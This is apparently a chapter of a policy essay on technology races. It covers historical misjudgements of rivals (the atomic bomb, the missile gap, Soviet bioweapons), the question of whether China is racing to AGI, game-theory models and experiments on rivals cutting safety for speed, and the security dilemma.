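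In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, calculated that an atomic bomb might need only a kilogram or so of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal. Their estimate was far too low, which made a German bomb look easier to build than it was. They admitted in their memorandum that they didn't know whether anyone else had thought of the idea, but because the underlying data were public, they thought it quite conceivable that Germany was already at work. They urged Britain to start even if it never meant to attack with the bomb, because they thought the best reply to a German bomb would be the threat of another.

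Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, reasoned the same way. He later recalled that he wanted the bomb only to make sure Germany would not use one, and that he never imagined his own side would (quoted in Miller, 2005).

The fear was mistaken. In 1942 the German army gave up leading the research because it did not expect a bomb in time to affect the war. Scientists continued a small programme aimed mostly at a reactor, but never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Allies learned this from Alsos, an American mission that followed the advancing armies in search of German nuclear scientists and their papers. Documents it found in Strasbourg in November 1944 convinced its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one. By then the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, employed more than 100,000 people.

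The Germans had made the opposite mistake. Bernstein and Cassidy describe how captured German scientists believed they were far ahead of the Allies until they heard the news from Hiroshima and realised they were far behind.

The Alsos findings did not stop the Allied project. In *Joseph Rotblat*, Underwood (2009) gives Rotblat's explanation of why his colleagues stayed. Some were curious to see whether the theory was right. Others thought a bomb would end the war with Japan quickly and save American lives. Some agreed that the work should have ended with the German threat, but feared harming their careers.

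Rotblat left the Manhattan Project before Christmas 1944. In a passage in *Joseph Rotblat*, he says he had doubted from the beginning that his presence was justified, but had stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut. The Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Spotlight* also connects his decision with his talks with Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who wanted the Allies to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb, and with a remark General Leslie Groves, the project's head, made in March 1944. As Rotblat remembered it, Groves said the project's main purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

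Officials accused Rotblat of spying and forbade him to tell his fellow scientists why he was leaving, according to *Rotblat* (2009). His departure was therefore unlikely to start one of the spirals that Glover described.

The decision to start the Allied bomb project still looks defensible, because a German bomb with no Allied counterpart would have been so dangerous that even a modest chance of it justified a great deal of work. The decision to continue is harder to defend, because the argument of 1940 no longer applied and the project had acquired other purposes. An actor that joins a race because of a rival would do well to decide in advance what evidence about that rival would make it leave.

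### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, and then launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap", meaning that the Soviet Union had or would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) traces the official estimates, which were secret, though their gist became public. A paper from the summer of 1961, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian (1961), adds the figure for that June.

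| Date of estimate | Period it covered | Soviet ICBM strength |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | mid-1960 to mid-1961 | 500 missiles possible |
| February 1960 | mid-1961 | 140–200 launchers |
| June 1961 | mid-1961 | 50–100 launchers |
| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 launchers |

Even the last figure was somewhat high. According to a later estimate, also from the Office of the Historian, the Soviet Union deployed its first type of ICBM on only four launchers, all at one site. In the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, Greg Thielmann counts two Soviet ICBMs deployed by the end of 1960 and adds that the United States never had fewer ICBMs than the Soviet Union in this period.

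American analysts could monitor Soviet ICBM tests, so they knew a good deal about how the missile performed, but very little about how many the Soviet Union was building. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, wrote in a briefing note of February 1961 that he and his colleagues would have preferred not to give numbers. They felt they had no choice, because the ICBM was the one threat to which the United States had no answer.

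The analysts got their numbers by working out what Soviet planners would need. According to the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, a force of 400 to 500 missiles ready to launch in mid-1961 would have given the Soviet Union a very high assurance of severely damaging American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites. The analysts saw no sign of the crash programme this would take. They settled on 140 to 200, which they thought would suit a government that wanted a substantial deterrent and some ability to strike first. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented. He thought the Soviet leaders wanted decisive superiority, and he forecast 880 missiles on launchers by mid-1964. A later estimate put the total for that date at 205 to 235.

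The Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) concluded that in about 1958 the Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs, which were powerful but too cumbersome, and to concentrate on a smaller successor. So the 1960 forecast was mainly wrong about timing. The Soviet Union did build a force of roughly the predicted size, but about three years late.

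Photographs from space did much to correct the error. Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, says that the first successful flight of the Corona spy satellite, in August 1960, reduced the uncertainty. It took a mission in late 1961 to prove that no ICBMs were hidden across unexplored Siberia.

By then John F. Kennedy had already campaigned on the gap in the 1960 presidential election and won. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, recalled in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that it took him three or four weeks in office to find that the gap was in America's favour. The United States had around 6,000 strategic nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union around 300.

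The administration still bought 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs, and the people involved give different explanations for this. McNamara said that missiles ordered in 1962 would take five to seven years to enter service, so he had to allow for what the Soviet Union might have by then. He planned for what he called the "most probable worst case". He also pointed out that the Air Force chief had wanted 3,000 missiles and one general had wanted 10,000.

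Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, remembered a more political reason. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jerome Wiesner* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986), he says McNamara called 1,000 the smallest number he could request without serious political trouble. Wiesner and Carl Kaysen, another White House adviser, had argued for 400. Both reasons may have played a part, but on Wiesner's account, a belief the government knew to be false still affected what it bought.

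Wiesner had first proposed keeping to the previous administration's plans. He argued that the Soviet Union would probably match any number of missiles the United States built, so the United States should decide how many it wanted the Soviet Union to have. Wiesner says nobody took him seriously. Officials debated how many missiles the Soviet Union would have, with little attention to how far that number depended on American orders.

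### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans their development, production and stockpiling. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its biological weapons programme. It set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that used pharmaceutical research as cover for military work. The whole programme came to employ tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

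The treaty has no inspection system, but American intelligence suspected that the Soviet Union was violating it, especially after anthrax killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found that plausible. In fact the anthrax had escaped from a military plant, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. Western governments began to grasp the scale of the programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain.

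The underestimate probably did not change the American decision to give up biological weapons. President Nixon's advisers thought that these weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, so giving them up made sense whatever the Soviet Union did. The harm was to defence, because a government that underestimates such a programme has less reason to prepare vaccines and treatments against it. The mistake would have been much more serious if the United States had wanted the weapons and held back only because it thought its rival was doing so. In an assurance game, signing a treaty that nobody can check is weak evidence of restraint.

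The Soviet Union also seems to have misjudged its rival. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were secretly continuing their own biological weapons programme. If so, this mistaken belief helped to sustain the Soviet programme, whose scale Western governments underestimated.

### Why the errors happen

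Secrecy played a part in all three cases, and it can make estimates too high or too low. It concealed how few missiles the Soviet Union had in 1960 and how many biological weapons scientists it had in 1980. The missile analysts reasoned that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not prove a lack of missiles. They were right, but failing to find missiles is stronger evidence that few exist when the search is good.

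For example, with invented numbers, suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a rival has a large hidden programme. If a search had only a 20 per cent chance of finding such a programme, finding nothing should lower the estimate to 44 per cent. If the search had a 90 per cent chance, finding nothing should lower it to 9 per cent. American analysts were closer to the first case in early 1960. By September 1961 they judged that they had good coverage of more than half of the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be.

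Where evidence is missing, planners often assume the worst. McNamara (1967) defended this practice in the speech *Mutual Deterrence*, saying that security depends on assuming "a worst plausible case". This is sensible if being caught unprepared would be much worse than wasting money. But cautious assumptions compound. Suppose an analyst estimates a missile force from the number of factories, the output of each and the share of missiles that reach a launcher. For each, the analyst uses a value with only a one-in-five chance of being too low. If the three are independent, there is less than a 1 per cent chance that all of them are that high, so anyone who reads the result as a best guess will be badly misled.

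Thielmann thinks belief in a missile gap arose partly because the public debate treated figures for what the Soviet Union could build as forecasts of what it would build. The Pentagon did not start presenting an estimate of the probable Soviet force until January 1960. That was an improvement, but the analysts had no better evidence than before, and their estimate for mid-1961 was still many times too high.

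Estimates also go wrong when people assume that a rival thinks as they do, an error intelligence analysts call mirror-imaging. Frisch and Peierls saw that a bomb was possible and supposed that German physicists might have seen the same. The American analysts expected Soviet planners to calculate as conservatively as they did themselves, and overlooked that the planners might not think their first missile worth building in quantity. Alibek and his colleagues could not believe that a powerful state would give up a weapon voluntarily. Mirror-imaging can also make a rival seem more trustworthy than it is, if a government that intends to keep a treaty assumes that the other signatories do too.

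Some of the people who make or use estimates gain from alarming ones. The Air Force, which would operate the new American missiles, usually gave the highest Soviet figures. The Army, which competed with the Air Force for money, often argued for lower ones. Thielmann notes that the high figures helped the Air Force as an institution and Democratic candidates politically, but McNamara thought that the Air Force had misread the data in good faith. When people gain from an estimate, it may still be right, but there is reason to ask for the evidence behind it.

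The rival may also gain from causing alarm. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". When his son asked why he exaggerated, he replied that the number of missiles mattered less than the Americans' belief in Soviet power. His bluff helped provoke an American build-up that left the Soviet Union further behind.

### Whether China is racing to the most advanced AI

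The same problems affect the current dispute over whether China is racing the US to AGI. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The White House titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. Sceptics think China is instead racing to put AI to use throughout its economy.

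Few people doubt that China wants to lead in AI in general. A 2017 government plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. People disagree about whether its government or any of its companies are trying to be first to AGI, and whether they would continue if the United States held back.

The best evidence that Chinese companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) comes from the companies themselves. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, said in 2024 that its goal was AGI, and that restrictions on advanced chips were a bigger obstacle than money. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, described AGI as a starting point and superintelligence as the final goal. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. The state-owned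 Bank of China also announced at least 1 trillion yuan of financing for the AI industry over five years in January 2025.

The sceptics can point to the government's own priorities. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, that China should become self-reliant in AI and direct its development strongly towards applications. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan, issued that August, calls for adoption of AI devices and agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

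Chinese companies have also spent much less than American ones. Meta alone invested more in 2025 than Alibaba had promised to invest over three years. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said there was at most a 20 per cent chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American laboratories within three to five years.

This evidence is inconclusive. Analysts in the 1950s knew that the Soviet Union could build many missiles and wrongly inferred that it would. Here, analysts could make the opposite mistake and infer a lack of ambition from low spending and modest forecasts, which may instead reflect a shortage of chips. Company statements are also weak evidence. A founder who talks about superintelligence may be trying to attract investors and staff, and an American company that warns about China may want something from its government. When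 OpenAI warned in March 2025 that the United States could lose its lead, it was also asking for freedom to train on copyrighted material.

The Chinese government's behaviour over chips is harder to interpret. In 2025 regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20, a chip that the American firm Nvidia had designed to comply with US export rules. A government determined to reach AGI as soon as possible would presumably have wanted every chip it could get. But a government that expected a long race might have accepted a delay to build up its own chipmakers.

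Some observations would fit one view much better than the other:

| What to observe | If China is racing to AGI | If China mainly wants adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Use of scarce chips | A few very large training projects | Many companies, regions and services |
| Access to better foreign chips | Leading laboratories buy all they can | Protecting Chinese chipmakers comes first |
| Official plans | Budgets and dates for AGI | Targets for use in industry and public services |
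| The strongest models and research | Growing secrecy | Continued publication |

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing work on fission, and correctly concluded that the research had become secret. A halt in publication is a less reliable sign of a secret project in AI, because a company may stop publishing simply to protect its profits.

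Americans deciding whether to hold back would benefit most from knowing how Chinese developers would respond. Promises made in official US–China talks reveal little about this unless each side can check them. How Chinese developers make progress may be more informative. If they depend heavily on following American methods, an American slowdown would slow them too, even if their government badly wanted to win. If they could reach AGI without an American lead to follow, American restraint might only let them catch up.

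## Why rivals give up safety for speed

An actor that goes ahead also has to decide how careful to be. Case B used invented figures for the extra risk from haste. Several researchers have modeled how much safety rivals would give up in a race and what would make them give up more. In two experiments from 2026, people and AI systems faced a similar choice.

### Capability minus safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. Only the winner's AI affects the outcome. It works as intended with probability *s*, where *s* is the winner's level of safety, and otherwise causes a shared disaster.

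Suppose one team has a capability of 0.9 and the other 0.6, and both choose a safety of 0.8. The stronger team wins with a score of 0.1 against −0.2, and the chance of disaster is 20 per cent. The weaker team could win instead by cutting its safety to just under 0.5, but that would raise the chance of disaster to slightly more than 50 per cent.

Whether a team gives up safety for speed depends on its enmity, *e*, which measures how much it minds losing to the other team. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the loser, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

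In the example, a weaker team with an enmity of 0.2 gets 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 by losing and just under 0.5 by overtaking, so it accepts defeat. With an enmity of 0.9, it gets only 0.08 by losing, so it overtakes.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can see this coming. Let *g* be the gap between their capabilities, here 0.3. When the leader chooses a safety of *s*, the laggard has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *g* to win. Winning that way is worth almost *s* − *g* to the laggard, and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The laggard is content to lose as long as

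(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − *g*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *g*/*e*.

The leader therefore chooses a safety of *g*/*e*, or full safety if the gap is at least as large as the enmity. The laggard's score matches the leader's, so the laggard would overtake if the leader were any more careful.

When two teams' capabilities differ by 0.3, an enmity of 0.9 leads to a safety level of one-third and a 67 per cent chance of disaster. An enmity of 0.5 leads to a 40 per cent chance, and an enmity of 0.3 or below eliminates the danger. If the teams are equally capable, even slight enmity leads them to choose no safety, which makes disaster certain.

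These figures are not forecasts. In the model, zero safety makes disaster certain, and each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. Some real safety work also makes a product more useful, so a team gives up less by doing it.

### Why it can be dangerous to know more

Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and *µ*. Safety can change a score by at most 1, so when *µ* is large, capability matters much more than cutting corners. They compare races in which no team knows any capability (even its own), each team knows only its own, or every team knows them all.

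The case where nobody knows anything is the easiest to solve. With two teams, each wins half the time. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *e* × *s*. The cut also makes disaster more likely in the half of races that the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected utility by ε/2. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(2*e*).

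The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | *µ* | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
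| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row of the table, the danger is lowest when teams don't know how they compare with their rivals. Such a team has an average chance of winning, so it has to take its own risks seriously, whereas a team that knows it is weak will seldom win and so will seldom be harmed by its own recklessness.

When teams know their rivals' capabilities as well as their own, a race can become safer or more dangerous. A leader that sees a wide gap can take full safety precautions. A strong team that sees an equally strong rival cuts corners, although it would have been careful if it had known only its own strength. As *µ* grows, close races become less common, but the chance that all the teams are weak shrinks faster. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 4, the risk is 8 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 23 per cent if each also knows its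 rival's.

Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning a harm from spreading true information. They doubt that anyone could do much to control what teams know, and warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. The result also applies only to knowledge of how capable a rival is, but knowing whether a rival has stopped work can make restraint easier.

More enmity always makes the race more dangerous. Adding teams usually does too, except when each team knows only its own capability and *µ* is large. With enmity at 0.5 and *µ* at 4, the risk is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five, because five teams are less likely to all be weak.

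A team may not know its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to that position, since they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Teams can judge their capability better as a technology matures, so the safest column of the table probably describes the early years of a race better than its end.

### How much luck there is

The highest score always wins in *Racing to the Precipice*, however small the lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the same model, with two states as the competitors. The chance that a state wins is

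1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead)),

where the lead is its score minus its rival's and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 1 and an 88 per cent chance when *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, luck disappears and the model turns into the one that Armstrong and colleagues built.

The effect is easiest to see with two states that know they are equally capable. If a state cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε*m*/4, and winning is again worth *e* × *s* more than losing. The cut also lowers its expected payoff by ε/2, because the state wins half the time. The gain equals the loss at *s* = 2/(*em*), with full safety as the maximum. At an enmity of 1, both states choose full safety if *m* is 2 or less, a safety of 0.5 if *m* is 4, and 0.2 if *m* is 10. Armstrong's equal teams, who take no precautions, are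 the extreme case.

It can therefore be safer for states to know only their own capabilities when a race is decisive, but when luck matters more, it is safer for each to know the other's as well. Close rivals then gain less from cutting corners, and weak states can see that the race is hopeless. In the paper's main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a *µ* of 1.44, knowing the rival's capability becomes safer once decisiveness falls below about 6. Even at the extreme, secrecy has little advantage, since Armstrong's formulas put the risk at about 49.5 per cent with or without knowledge of the rival.

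Emery-Xu and colleagues use past races to illustrate the model. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed everyone that the Soviet Union and the United States were closely matched. The Americans hurried their own satellite programme; a launch failed in December and another succeeded in January. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without starting a race.

They also argue that secrecy did harm in the missile gap, because reliable information about the Soviet force might have prevented the American build-up. But the Kennedy administration had such information by late 1961 and still bought 1,000 missiles, which weakens the example. Researchers also cannot test a model with cases they chose to illustrate it.

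The atomic bomb is their example of a race that became more decisive over time. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing their results. By 1942, American and British officials had a much clearer idea of what a bomb would require. Spending on the Manhattan Project reached 0.4 per cent of American national income in 1944. The project went ahead with its first test even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The American entry into the war in December 1941 explains much of this equally well.

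If decisiveness does rise as a technology matures, rivals will be most tempted to cut corners near the end of the race, when their systems are most powerful. Rivals also act on how decisive they believe the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that exaggerated claims of rapid and certain progress could therefore reduce safety.

The danger of a wide gap between rivals depends partly on how hostile they are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study when states use a technology before they have learned to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard avoids the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But when hostility is high, a wider gap makes the race more dangerous, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of this work.

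So far the models have treated the race like Case B, where only the first project to finish imposes its risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's tests are dangerous too, which is closer to Case A. Both states then become less careful, because each state's precautions still slow it down but now remove only part of the danger. If neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, enmity is 0.9, and the loser's safety counts as much as the winner's, each state chooses 45 per cent less safety than if only the winner's counted. The exception is a race mild enough that both states choose full safety. This gives a leader some reason to help a laggard with safety.

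A state's own caution gives it limited protection, because even a state that minds a disaster more than its rival does will reduce its safety when it expects the rival to cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies might be in this position against autocracies, although the suggestion rests on an analogy with how democracies treat casualties in war.

### How many firms, and how much they can spend

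Firms that work on safety use money, computers and staff that could have gone into speed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how firms divide these resources between the two. In the model, when more firms share the same total, they put more of it into speed. AGI then arrives after less safety work and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

In their model, each firm expects to benefit from reaching AGI if the number of firms is below a critical level, but above that level firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well try to win. An actor in the earlier assurance game reasons the same way once it expects its rival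 to go ahead.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. If the number of firms is below the critical number, it also makes AGI safer, because each firm can spend more on safety as well as speed, but above that number it makes AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with only a few firms. Dziuda favours combining fewer competitors with more support for those that remain.

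Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that a firm can sometimes gain by committing itself to slower and safer work. If the commitment is convincing, its competitors slow down too, and all the firms may be better off. In the replaceability argument, by contrast, the rival goes ahead whatever the actor does. The rival's response depends on its incentives in both cases, so an actor has to know something about those incentives before relying on either argument.

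In the models, a larger number of competitors usually makes a race more dangerous, but adding a competitor means something different in each. In *Racing to the Precipice*, every new team brings its own capability, so a larger field is more likely to include a team strong enough to be careful. This explains the exception described above. In the market model, fragmentation divides a fixed pool of resources into smaller parts. Breaking up a large AI company would have a similar effect, whereas a wealthy new entrant is closer to the extra team in *Racing to the Precipice*.

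The two models also differ on whether a race can end without a winner. Armstrong and colleagues assume that some team always builds the AI, so their model cannot show whether everyone would be better off without it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues allow for a race that nobody wins, and in their model, firms in a crowded market would be better off without the technology.

### People in a simulated AI race

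In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han tested how real players behave in a race. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and their main analysis covers 338 of them. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. The participants averaged 28.5 years old, and 44 per cent were South African.

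Each participant played a company racing against one rival. In every round, both chose safe or unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. A safe choice moved the company forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. Each round had the deadlock payoffs described earlier, so an unsafe choice earned more whatever the rival did. When the choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a one-in-five chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds.

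The company that had moved furthest won 100 units, worth £2, or half of that in a tie. A winner then risked a setback that would wipe out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner that had chosen unsafely half the time had a 30 per cent chance of a setback. The loser kept its small earnings and faced no such risk.

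| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants | Unsafe choices (from round 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and both were wrong. They expected people to choose more safely when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks, which they measured with a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe choices.

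People chose unsafely more often when the maximum risk was only 10 per cent. However, the experimenters added that group later, after the first results surprised them. South Africans also made up 69 per cent of that group, compared with 23 per cent of the group with a 60 per cent maximum, so the difference in risk may not be the only reason for the difference in choices.

The games described earlier suggest why maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent might produce similar behaviour. If players had to be either safe or unsafe for the whole race, any maximum between about 52 and 92 per cent would make it an assurance game, so in both these groups a player's best choice would depend mainly on what it expected its rival to do. At 10 per cent, the only equilibrium is for both players to be unsafe.

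The rest of the analysis, which the experimenters did not plan in advance, also fits this explanation. Participants were more likely to choose unsafely if their rival had just done so. Their odds of doing so were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to roughly 65 to 70 per cent. Participants who chose unsafely in the first round also tended to do so later.

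This is the study's best evidence that unsafe behaviour spreads between rivals, but it isn't proof, because some pairs may have been more reckless from the start. In an analysis that gives each pair its own baseline, the estimated effect of the rival's last move falls by more than half and just misses the usual standard for statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker, despite the paper's title. After rounds in which both companies had been safe, players who were behind chose unsafely more often, but this difference was statistically significant in only one of the four models that included race position, and only narrowly (*p* = 0.048). After rounds in which the player had chosen unsafely and the rival safely, players who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose unsafely again.

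The participants were recruited online and played alone, with a few pounds at stake. A laboratory director or a head of government has advisers, more time and far more to lose. Participants could also always see their rival's past choices, progress and accumulated risk, and the company with more steps always won. The experiment therefore can't show whether secrecy or luck, which are important in the models, would have made people more careful.

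A larger difference is that the setback affected only a winner, so a player could avoid it by losing. Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that at a maximum of 90 per cent, the best simple strategy is to start safely and then copy the rival. Against a reckless rival, a player who does this stays half a step behind, never wins and never faces a setback. Losing would not protect a player from a shared disaster. That player would have reason to worry about the rival's carelessness as well as its own, and might respond by being more careful or by deciding that its own care made little difference.

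### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, gave the same game to seven language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The models included Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and smaller systems from OpenAI and Google. Each model produced 60 sequences of choices, which the researchers compared with those of 340 people from the earlier experiment.

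| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

The players differed in ways that can't be seen in the averages. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences into eleven common patterns, and people's sequences appeared in all of them. For GPT-5-nano, 95 per cent of sequences fell into three patterns, all mostly safe. Claude Opus 5 chose unsafely in nearly every round when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, so its choices changed with risk much more than people's did. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but its choices did not depend strongly on anything the researchers measured.

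The rival's last move was the best predictor of people's next choice. Among the language models, this was clearly true only of Claude Sonnet 5. The best predictor for GPT-5-nano was its position in the race, and for two of the Gemini models it was the maximum risk. A government that used language models to rehearse a technology race could therefore get opposite results depending on which model it picked.

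Pham and colleagues could also get opposite results by telling some models that they were playing a cautious or an adventurous executive. Moving from the most cautious description to the most adventurous raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. By contrast, people's own attitudes to risk had almost no connection with how they played.

It is not clear how well the language models understood the race, because a model can make a sensible-looking choice without working out the consequences. In a detailed test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time. But it correctly updated the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and correctly calculated an expected payoff only 17 per cent of the time. Larger models may do much better.

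Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies. GPT-5-nano chose unsafely 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Theoretical models usually predict a steady increase as competitors are added, but neither AI system showed one. However, adding companies also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so these races cannot isolate the effect of the number of competitors.

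## When fear alone starts a race, and when talk prevents it

The players in the simulated race could see whether their rival had just cut a corner, and many responded by cutting one too. A race can also start before either side has done anything, because each fears what the other is about to do. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. His example, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), is a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may fire first because he thinks the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects him to shoot.

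The political scientist Robert Jervis studied a slower version, the security dilemma. Few weapons are purely defensive, so a state that arms to protect itself makes its neighbours less safe, and they arm in turn. He used the assurance game to describe this and thought the spiral happened partly because leaders did not understand it.

Two rational leaders who both know they are in an assurance game should be able to settle on mutual restraint, which both prefer. But Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, show that when leaders can't see each other's payoffs, even a slight suspicion that the other side is set on arming can make both sides arm.

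### How a small doubt spreads

In their model, two actors decide at the same time whether to go ahead, which here means acquiring new weapons. Arming costs an actor *c*, which includes money and anything else its leader has to give up. Each actor knows its own *c* but not its rival's. An actor that arms alone gains *μ* from being ahead, and an actor that holds back while its rival arms loses *d*. The actor's payoffs are:

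| | Rival holds back | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor holds back** | 0 | −*d* |
| **Actor arms** | *μ* − *c* | −*c* |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival arms. Arming then has an expected payoff of (1 − *p*)*μ* − *c*, and holding back has one of −*pd*. The actor arms if

*c* < (1 − *p*)*μ* + *pd*.

An actor with a cost below *μ* is a committed type, which arms even if it is sure that its rival won't. An actor with a cost between *μ* and *d* is a conditional type, which arms only if it thinks its rival is likely enough to arm. When both actors are conditional types, the table is an assurance game.

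In an invented example, *μ* is 0.05, *d* is 1.1, and an actor's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Only 5 per cent of actors are then committed types, and the rest would like both sides to hold back.

Each actor knows that its rival is at least 5 per cent likely to arm. With *p* at 0.05, the right-hand side of the inequality is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1.1 = 0.1025, so actors with costs of up to 0.1025 arm as well. But every actor can work this out, so each must treat its rival as at least 10.25 per cent likely to arm. That raises the cutoff to 0.158, and the reasoning repeats.

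| Rounds of reasoning | Actors with costs below this arm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.1025 |
| 2 | 0.158 |
| 5 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.71 |
| 13 | 0.98 |
| 14 | more than 1 |

After 14 rounds the cutoff is higher than anyone's cost, so everyone arms. In 90 per cent of meetings, both actors are conditional types, and they end up in a race that neither wants. Each may even think the other is very unlikely to be aggressive, but still fear that it will arm, mostly because it is afraid too.

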